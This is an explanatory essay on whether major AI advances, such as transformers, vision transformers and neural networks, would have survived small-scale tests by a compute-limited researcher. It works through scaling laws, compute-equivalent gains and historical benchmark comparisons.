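# Major AI advances whose value appeared only after costly large-scale tests

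## How an AI idea is tested, and how a researcher short of compute would decide

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Training tunes these values until the program does its task well. Progress comes partly from new ideas about how to build and train these networks and partly from using more computing power on them. Researchers have far more ideas than they have the computing power to try at full size, so they try them at small scale and carry forward the ones that work.

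Researchers can usually judge an idea well from small trials. But several of the field's most important advances looked weak in such trials, or no better than the methods they later displaced, until someone paid for a very large one. Examples include neural networks themselves and the scaling of language models up to GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. The question is whether a researcher who had to ration computing power would have rejected these ideas. It also arises for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each piece of text, and for reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model learns to work through problems from rewards for right answers. Answering it requires some vocabulary and a fairly strict definition of the researcher.

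### What compute is and what it buys

A model's parameters are its adjustable values. A language model learns from text, which software first cuts into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Compute is the arithmetic that training requires, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

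For a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. A prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that attention typically used less than 10% of the total compute for the models it compared.

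For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule includes only the parameters used on each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active per token. The model was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

More compute lowers a language model's loss, which measures its prediction error. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of the training data.

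Exam scores can mislead when models are small. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, notes that multiple-choice tests require an ability to handle the format, which base models tend to acquire only at surprisingly large scale. A small model can therefore fail such a test for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a fitted formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. Microsoft AI uses this form:

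L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A sets the size of the part above the floor, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an α of about 0.05 for compute. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%.

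A scaling law is a straight line when the part of the loss above the floor is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Extending the line far beyond the measured range may therefore be unreliable.

### The baseline, and how laboratories compare against it

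A loss figure means little by itself, so researchers have to compare the new idea with a baseline, the best established method, properly tuned. The comparison depends heavily on tuning, which means choosing training settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each change to the parameters, largely by trial. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly drawn settings gave a loss close to the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 settings at each size, and needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

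A careless small test can thus make a new method look too good if the baseline is poorly tuned, or look like a failure if the method itself is. The second error is the greater risk with an unfamiliar method, because nobody yet knows which settings suit it.

With a scaling law for the baseline, researchers can convert a difference in loss into a difference in compute. They use the law to find how much compute the baseline would need to reach the new method's loss, then divide that by the compute the new method used. The result is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute, and a gain below 1 means the new method is less compute-efficient than the baseline. If the gain changes with the amount of compute, the idea is scale-dependent.

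Compute is counted in FLOP rather than hours because programmers have often spent years speeding up the established designs, so measuring in hours makes newer ones look worse than they are. The choice of measure can determine whether a design looks like an improvement. Microsoft AI reports that one variant of its architecture had a gain of 1.03 in FLOP but only 0.82 in training time, where a figure below 1 is a loss.

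Laboratories test an idea on a series of models of increasing size. Reflection used models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters before the full run at 23 billion. It accepted a change only if the change reliably improved compute efficiency across the series and did not harm stability or later tests. It treated differences under 5% as noise, and it found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. Microsoft AI uses a similar method because, it says, the apparent benefits of an innovation often diminish as compute increases. Testing this way helps filter out ideas that work only in small models, but it can also reject ideas that do poorly in small models and would do well in large ones.

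### Three costs that are easy to confuse

When people say an advance was expensive, they may mean the cost of having the idea and first trying it, of showing that it is valuable, or of using it at full size. These costs can differ by many orders of magnitude.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 innovations later used in two well-known families of open models, Llama and DeepSeek. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible amount. One of the innovations was the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The first stage of training for Beam, which is also a transformer, took roughly 80,000 times as much compute.

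Neither number measures the compute needed to show that the transformer was worth having. Barnett says that demonstrating that an innovation still works at scale may take far more compute than introducing it, that the evidence is often spread over several later papers, and that failed experiments mostly go unreported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the scale at which researchers conceive an idea from the scale at which its main benefits appear, and notes that ideas that help only at high compute may well turn up first in small experiments. The fact that an idea took little compute to discover is therefore no evidence that its value can be demonstrated with little compute.

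Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used company accounts to estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. Most of the spending went to experiments, training data generation, and models that were never released, so only some of it paid for showing that ideas work.

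Rationing compute most hinders the tests that show whether an idea is valuable. The first trial often needs little enough compute to go ahead anyway, and a company will pay for full-scale use once it is convinced of the idea's value.

### The rationing researcher

Each advance has a decisive run, the experiment that convinced the field of the idea's value. The rationing researcher has a test budget of 1% of that run's compute for the idea, and decides by one of two rules.

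Under the level rule, the researcher drops an idea unless it beats the baseline within the test budget. Under the slope rule, the researcher keeps an idea that improves steadily relative to the baseline across at least three small sizes, even if it is still behind. Two sizes are too few to show whether the improvement is steady. If an idea had compute-equivalent gains of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 at three successive sizes, the researcher would drop it under the level rule, because every gain is below 1, but keep it under the slope rule. An idea with gains of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 would pass the level rule, but the slope rule would give no reason to keep it.

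The definition relies on hindsight. No real researcher could have set a budget this way, because nobody knows beforehand how large the decisive run will be. But it allows experiments from very different decades to be compared on the same basis. The 1% figure is also only a convention, so each verdict is worth checking at 0.1% and 10%. If an idea rejected at 1% would be accepted at 10%, the rejection reflects the size of the budget more than rationing itself.

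Evidence supports using the level rule to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 different collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured how often a small comparison picks the collection that gives the better large model. Comparing at a single size of 150 million parameters, which uses about 2% of the compute of a full-size run, picked the better collection for about 80% of pairs. Eight methods of fitting a trend over several sizes and extending it did no better for the same compute. It is much less clear whether this result carries over to new architectures or new training methods, and a comparison at one size cannot reveal that two curves are going to cross.

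### A worked example: 1% of GPT-3

GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute, estimated as six times the product of those two numbers, was 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 1% budget is about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens and listed the compute for each, so readers can see what a researcher with that budget could have trained.

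| Test budget | FLOP | Largest single model within budget | Sizes affordable together, from the smallest up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^20 | 125 million parameters | 125 million only |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 billion | 125, 350 and 760 million |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^22 | 13 billion | six sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion |

At 1%, a researcher who follows the level rule can train the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which uses about three quarters of the compute budget. The next size up, 2.7 billion, would need 1.5 times the whole budget. A researcher who follows the slope rule has to train several models within the same budget, so the largest can have only 760 million parameters. Two of the three sizes that fit are below half a billion parameters, where Reflection found little signal in its own tests. At 0.1%, only one model fits, so there is no slope to measure. None of these budgets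 leaves much compute for tuning.

A researcher can shrink the experiment by cutting parameters and tokens together, rather than keeping the number of tokens fixed. A model of 17.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens also takes 1% of GPT-3's training compute, because both numbers are a tenth of GPT-3's. When both shrink in proportion, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million, by Lourie and colleagues' count. A researcher can therefore do a lot of careful tuning with little compute, provided that the idea has any visible effect at those sizes.

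The cost of this much compute now looks modest. By Denain and Wu's formula for converting FLOP into rental cost, GPT-3's training compute would cost around $700,000 and the 1% test around $7,000, using Nvidia H800 chips that run at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour each. Training was more expensive in 2020, on older chips. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they could not retrain the model because of the cost.

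### Dropping a good idea, funding a bad one

A rule for rationing compute can drop a good idea or give compute to a bad one, and with the same evidence, reducing one error increases the other. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) proposes using small runs to estimate the probability that a change will beat the baseline by a worthwhile margin at full scale, and taking the change further if that probability exceeds 90%. Raising the threshold to 99% would let through fewer bad ideas, but also fewer good ones. Better measurement helps reduce both errors. *Signal and Noise* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that small tests are most likely to pick the wrong winner when the scores are noisy or close together.

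A researcher who follows the level rule drops any good idea that is still behind when the budget runs out, and funds the ideas Microsoft AI warns about, whose early lead later disappears. Following the slope rule keeps some ideas that pull ahead only later, but it means trusting trends that may not continue.

An old dispute about the transformer shows that this trust can be misplaced. The design includes normalization layers, which keep the values passing through the network within a stable range. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting these layers before each main operation rather than after it. When Lourie and colleagues re-ran the comparison with models of up to 134 million parameters, "before" scaled better over the sizes they tested. They then extended the two scaling laws and found that "after" eventually overtook if each design had its own floor E, but "before" stayed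 ahead if both shared one. Both calculations used the same runs, and small runs provide very little evidence about the floor, so a researcher looking only at the extended curves could have backed either design.

The mistake of funding a bad idea is also easier to notice than that of dropping a good one, because it produces a bill and a disappointing result. A good idea that gets dropped usually leaves nothing to reveal the mistake, unless another group with a larger budget picks it up later.

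## Why an idea's advantage can grow with scale

A good idea can perform worse than a baseline in a small test but better in a large one if its loss falls faster with compute. This can happen even if the idea stays the same and both loss curves are smooth, as long as their slopes differ. Simple algebra gives the point where the curves cross and the size of the advantage beyond it.

### How two curves cross

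Suppose a baseline and a new method have the same loss floor E and differ only in their reducible loss, the part above that floor. At compute C, the reducible loss is a·C^(−α) for the baseline and b·C^(−β) for the new method. The new method starts behind because b is larger than a, but it improves faster because β is larger than α.

To find the compute-equivalent gain, take a baseline trained with compute C and ask how much compute, C_new, the new method needs to match it. At that point the two reducible losses are equal:

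b·C_new^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C_new gives (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β). The gain is the baseline's compute divided by that amount:

f(C) = C / C_new = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

If α = β, the gain is the same at every scale. If β > α, the gain grows as a power of compute, and if β < α, it shrinks. The gain is 1 at the break-even point, C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α)). In terms of C*, the gain is f(C) = (C/C*)^(1−α/β).

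With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the exponent in the formula is 0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. If the two methods break even at 10^17 FLOP, they compare as follows.

| Baseline's compute (FLOP) | New method's reducible loss at the same compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 20% higher | 0.16 |
| 10^14 | 15% higher | 0.25 |
| 10^15 | 10% higher | 0.4 |
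| 10^17 | equal | 1 |
| 10^20 | 13% lower | 4 |
| 10^22 | 21% lower | 10 |

A researcher who follows the level rule tests the method at 10^15 FLOP, finds that it needs two and a half times the baseline's compute, and drops it. A researcher who follows the slope rule also runs the comparison at 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP, sees the gain climb from 0.16 to 0.25 to 0.4, and keeps the idea. Extending that trend gives the correct break-even point, 10^17 FLOP, but a small error in the slope can move the estimate a long way. A researcher who measured the 10% gap at 10^15 FLOP correctly, but thought the exponents differed by 0.01 instead of 0.02, would expect break-even at 10^19 FLOP.

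How much this matters depends on the size of the decisive run. If that run used 10^22 FLOP, a test with 1% of the budget would use 10^20 FLOP. The gain at that scale is already fourfold, so the idea would pass the level rule. It would fail the rule only if the break-even point were above the test budget, and then the gain at the decisive run, which uses 100 times as much compute, could be at most 100^0.2, or about 2.5. A bigger difference between the exponents would raise that limit, but with exponents like these, crossing curves alone cannot turn a failure at 1% into a tenfold gain at full size.

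### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-measured example is the transformer's growing advantage over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before it. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. During training, a transformer processes all of a passage's tokens at once, and attention lets each token use information directly from every earlier one.

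In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. In the November 2026 revision, the transformers have about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The team trained both on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, they searched separately for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. They used a single-layer LSTM because a two-layer version did worse at every size.

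The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 at a lower loss. The gain was about 77 when extrapolated to the compute scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20 to 50 with a cruder method, comparing the compute behind the first transformers' translation results with that of the best earlier systems.

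The transformer is therefore a clear example of a gain that grows with scale, but not of an idea that looked bad in small tests. The two fitted laws cross at about 10^13 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute a transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3. If the laws hold, a researcher with 1% of the 2017 compute would have measured a gain above 10, and one with 0.1% a gain above 5. Either researcher would have kept the transformer under the level rule. Later refinements do not explain the result, since a transformer rebuilt with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost as high. The difference in slope also took little compute to detect. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip that dates from 2017.

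Gundlach and colleagues also measured the improvements that came after the transformer by removing them one at a time from a model of 3.6 million parameters. Most were small. A newer way of encoding each token's position improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function, the simple operation that each unit of the network applies to its input, improved it by 17%. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the older version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient when measured. The researchers suggest that removing one part exaggerates its value because the rest of the design has come to depend on it.

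The total gain at this small scale is far below what others had reported for the field. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain, and could account for a gain of about 76-fold after adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts models and better ways of splitting text into tokens.

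Scale dependence accounts for most of the gap. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the researchers' figure for 2023 compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone gives an extrapolated 352-fold gain. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

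If most of the gain comes from one old change, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and assume that each is twice as efficient as a dense transformer of the same period. The series shows no progress relative to dense transformers, because the gain stays at a factor of two, but its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM. This growth requires only larger models, with no new invention.

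### How far to trust the LSTM comparison

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about five orders of magnitude more compute. Two curves that diverge in small models might run parallel in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. When they made the gap 25% narrower or wider, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version, so their large share is a more robust finding than the total.

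The LSTM may also have been a weaker baseline than it needed to be. Gundlach and colleagues did take some care with it. For instance, they left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers trained on stretches of 128. Researchers had also spent years finding good settings for transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues say they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They say a thorough search for settings at every size might improve the LSTM's slope.

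*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer for the same compute. The gap measured between transformers and the LSTMs of the 2010s therefore does not show that every network that reads text in sequence must scale badly.

Poor tuning is most likely to hide an idea's advantage when that advantage is small, so a larger test makes a scale-dependent idea easier to recognise before anyone knows how to tune it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had yet invented the transformer. Someone who built a very poor one today would still notice its advantage, because at current scale it might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times. At small scale, where a well-made transformer is better by a factor of 8, a poor one could easily be worse than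 an LSTM.

Research on speech offers independent evidence that the slopes differ. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both designs to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, which multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as models grew.

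They could fit both designs with the same floor. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found floors close to 1.9 for all their designs. The similarity matters because different floors can reverse an extrapolation, as they did in Lourie and colleagues' test of where to put the transformer's normalization layers.

Scale can also change the ranking of architectures other than LSTMs. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one could change with scale.

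### A crossing that depends on data

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed a crossing directly in image recognition. The established design was the convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The vision transformer drops most of this built-in structure. It cuts the image into square patches, treats them like tokens, and has to learn from examples how they relate to one another.

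Vision transformers trained on 1.3 million images, with little protection against memorising them, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Researchers then trained both designs on random subsets of a private Google collection of 303 million images. One vision transformer, slightly faster to run than the convolutional network it was compared with, did much worse with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. The convolutional networks also levelled off sooner as the number of images grew. Their built-in assumptions substitute for examples, so those assumptions help most when examples are scarce.

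This crossover depends on the amount of data rather than compute itself. When both designs were trained on the full dataset, the vision transformer needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The largest vision transformer took about a quarter of the chip time of the best convolutional network trained on the same images.

The result of a small test therefore depends on what the researcher cuts. Reducing the collection to 1% leaves 3 million images, and the 9-million result suggests that the vision transformer would lose badly. Keeping the whole collection and training small models on it briefly gives the vision transformer a much fairer test. A researcher with little compute could still have kept the whole collection, because images use no compute until someone trains on them. However, few researchers outside Google had a collection of this size, and those without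 one would have had to use fewer images.

In the same experiments, a hybrid that feeds a convolutional network's output into a transformer slightly outperformed the pure vision transformer at small compute budgets. The level rule would therefore have favoured the hybrid, but its advantage disappeared in larger models.

### Small tests of newer ideas

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether changes to the transformer help more as models grow. They first sorted the changes into "compute-independent" ones, which should help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which should help mainly in large models. They then trained nanoGPT, a compact public version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and about 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps per run. They tried the changes one at a time, then three of them together.

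Both of the compute-dependent changes simplify attention. In multi-query attention, parallel parts of the attention operation share some of their stored data, which saves memory. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Sanderson and colleagues reported these gains:

| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
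| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

According to these figures, the compute-dependent changes hurt the smaller model and did almost nothing for the larger one. The level rule drops both changes, but two model sizes are too few to reach a decision with the slope rule.

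However, the figures are weak evidence, because the listed gains conflict with the losses. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418, lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. Sanderson and colleagues define gain so that a change has a gain of at least 1 if it reaches the unmodified model's final loss within the same number of steps, yet they list 0.96 for sparse attention. Multi-query attention has the same inconsistency, by a much smaller margin. Judged by loss alone, both changes passed the test in the larger model.

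The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent advances also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments did not test the two advances that matter most to the argument, the transformer and mixture-of-experts. Every model tested was already a transformer, and the team did not build a mixture-of-experts version. It classified both advances as compute-dependent based on published results.

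Josephson (2025), a member of the team, drew on this work in an Epoch AI article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He argued that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions, because developing and validating them took a great deal of compute.

The transformer already beats the LSTM in very small language models, and its inventors' own experiments were tiny by present standards, so its value did not appear only in large-scale tests. Multi-query attention is a poor example for a different reason. It makes a finished model faster to run, which a test of training loss cannot detect at any scale. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token in a small model from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with slightly worse predictions. Anyone could have calculated from the design how much memory it would save in a large model.

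A more general objection is that a small test only has to show enough for a researcher to forecast an idea's full benefit, which is possible when the gain grows along a steady curve. In the worked example, three runs of 10^15 FLOP or less were enough to predict break-even at 10^17 FLOP, even though the new method did worse in all three. Researchers can still miss the gain if they test at only one size or if their measurements are too noisy to show a trend.

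The researcher Tom Davidson had earlier put a version of this argument to Josephson, pointing out that researchers can extrapolate and that progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments were close to the size of the largest models. Josephson answered that the "small" experiments of leading laboratories now run on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is probably enough to reveal a compute-dependent idea. This weakens his case, because a test with 1% of the compute of a leading model's training run is about that size, so by his own account the rationing researcher would probably see the effect.

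The objection is also limited by its examples. The transformer and the other advances in this debate are famous because their effects were large, and large effects are the easiest to see in a small test. They are weak evidence about ideas with modest gains, because noise can hide those gains at small scale even when they grow with scale.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not measure how much of the field's progress came from better text. Patel and Han measured this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.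 Over the whole period, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

This conflicts with the LSTM results less than it appears to. Patel and Han's earliest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers that contributes most to Gundlach and colleagues' total. Both teams found that later changes to the model added little at small scale. They disagree about data. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with only a 3-fold improvement, a figure they took from other people's work. If Patel and Han's larger figure is right, better data could explain the part of the 22,000-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation leaves unexplained, and some of what they attribute to scale.

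Patel and Han are cautious about their result because 10^19 FLOP is a small amount of compute. They argue that better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because they prevent failures that become more likely as models and runs get bigger. A test too small for those failures to occur can't show the benefit of preventing them. Even the slope rule may fail to identify such an idea, since there is no gap to narrow until the baseline starts to break down.

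They also suspect that the gains from better data shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text helps at low compute but helps less as compute grows, until not filtering works better. A researcher who followed the level rule would approve such a filter based on small tests, and the full-size model would be worse as a result.

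## Neural networks before abundant compute and data

For most of the half-century before 2012, other methods matched or beat neural networks on the problems researchers had the resources to test. This was because researchers lacked sufficient compute and labelled examples, and some of the training techniques now in everyday use did not yet exist. These limits eased at different times, so any judgement of neural networks depends on what researchers could have measured in a given year.

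### From the perceptron to a reader of zip codes

The University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* starts with the perceptron, a mathematical model of a brain cell that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a one if the total passes a threshold. It can separate two classes only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, divides them. According to Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert objected that the perceptron could not compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and that computers lacked the power large networks would need.

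Extra layers between input and output solve the first problem, but they are hard to train because it is not obvious how much each inner weight contributed to an error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to correct each weight.

Three years later Yann LeCun and others used backpropagation to train a small convolutional network on handwritten digits from American zip codes. The network had about 9,760 parameters, and the training set had 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misclassified 5.0% of the test digits. Each image required about 64,000 multiplications, so the training run took roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP.

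Deeper networks should have done better, but they were very hard to train. The error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through each layer, so the early layers barely learn. Many researchers concluded that nobody could train a deep network from random starting weights. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, disagreed. In the 2017 reissue of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they argued that deep networks had needed far more computation and labelled data.

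### Why small datasets favoured other methods

A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so it can overfit by learning accidental features of its training examples. When examples are few, many sets of weights fit them equally well, and most do badly on new cases. Built-in assumptions therefore help most when examples are scarce, as when convolutional networks outperformed vision transformers on smaller datasets. More examples rule out the bad weights, and the flexible model then does better than one with stronger built-in assumptions, provided someone can pay for the compute to train it on them.

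The main rival to neural networks in the 1990s was the support vector machine. It finds the boundary between two classes with the widest margin on either side, and only the examples near the boundary affect the result. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) tested it on the postal digits. All but the simplest version had a lower error than the 5.1% of LeNet 1, a convolutional network designed for the task. The support vector machine also trained faster.

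This result fits the usual account of overfitting only loosely. LeNet 1 had built-in knowledge of images, while the support vector machine had none and would have done equally well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. One version of the support vector machine had more than 100 million free parameters, but the wide margin protected it from overfitting. Researchers introduced strong assumptions about images when they worked with photographs, for which they designed by hand the features that a classifier would use.

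LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that their networks were "starved for training data" on the postal digits. They assembled MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits, and built larger networks to use it. The table gives their results, along with the support vector machine's error in Cortes and Vapnik's benchmark, which was the same size.

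| Classifier | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | about 3,000 | 1.7% |
| Plain network without convolution | about 123,300 | 1.6% |
| LeNet 4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| Support vector machine | more than 100 million | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5, with distorted copies of the digits | about 60,000 | 0.9% |
| Three LeNet 4 networks combined, with distorted copies | not given | 0.7% |

With more data, the networks matched and then outperformed the support vector machine. The comparison is a little unfair to the support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik prepared in two weeks and trained without distorted copies. The plain network's results are hard to reconcile with the overfitting account, because it did fairly well despite having twice as many weights as training examples. LeCun and colleagues called this something of a mystery and guessed that training keeps the weights small at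 first, which limits the network's flexibility.

### A ranking that changed with the amount of text

The clearest measurement of how the ranking of methods can depend on the amount of data comes from language processing. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before designing a better method, they tried training existing ones on much more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. Banko and Brill used a billion words, while earlier work on this problem had used at most a million.

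They trained four methods, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, with no sign of levelling off at a billion words. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the ranking of the methods changed as the amount of text grew. A very simple learner that counted only the words immediately before and after the gap was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The worst learner at a million words improved a great deal. Even the worst method did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million.

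A researcher in 2000 would have had trouble predicting how much more text would help. When Banko and Brill plotted the accuracy of the best-known method up to a million words, the curve seemed to be flattening, as if more text would add little. This was partly because the plot used a linear axis for the number of words, and logarithmic growth always appears to flatten on a linear axis. With a logarithmic axis, the researcher might have been able to predict the further gains from the slope.

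The experiment is an imperfect parallel to neural networks. None of the methods was a deep network, and Banko and Brill ran the learners in the companion paper without tuning. The simple learner also saw less of each sentence than its rivals, so it was bound to fall behind eventually. More text is not always enough, either. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested Banko and Brill's suggestion with a billion words and found that the estimated frequencies of some words still had not converged.

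Banko and Brill advised researchers to build larger labelled collections and spend less effort comparing methods on small ones. Most research on photographs still relied on small collections. Until the late 2000s, the commonly used ones held tens of thousands of images.

### Graphics cards and very large plain networks

A graphics card, or GPU, performs many simple calculations at once, which suits the repeated multiplications in a neural network. Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use one for anything besides graphics had to translate the problem into drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards, and by 2009 Rajat Raina and others were training networks on GPUs.

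Interest in deep networks had already revived. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, partly credits a 2006 paper by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov on pre-training, which prepares a network on unlabelled data before the main training. In 2009, deep LSTMs won three handwriting competitions.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether any of the newer refinements were necessary. They trained large plain networks on MNIST, without convolution or pre-training, using ordinary backpropagation from random starting weights and an activation function from the 1990s. They applied new distortions to the training digits on every pass, so the same image rarely appeared twice. Training on a single GPU was 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

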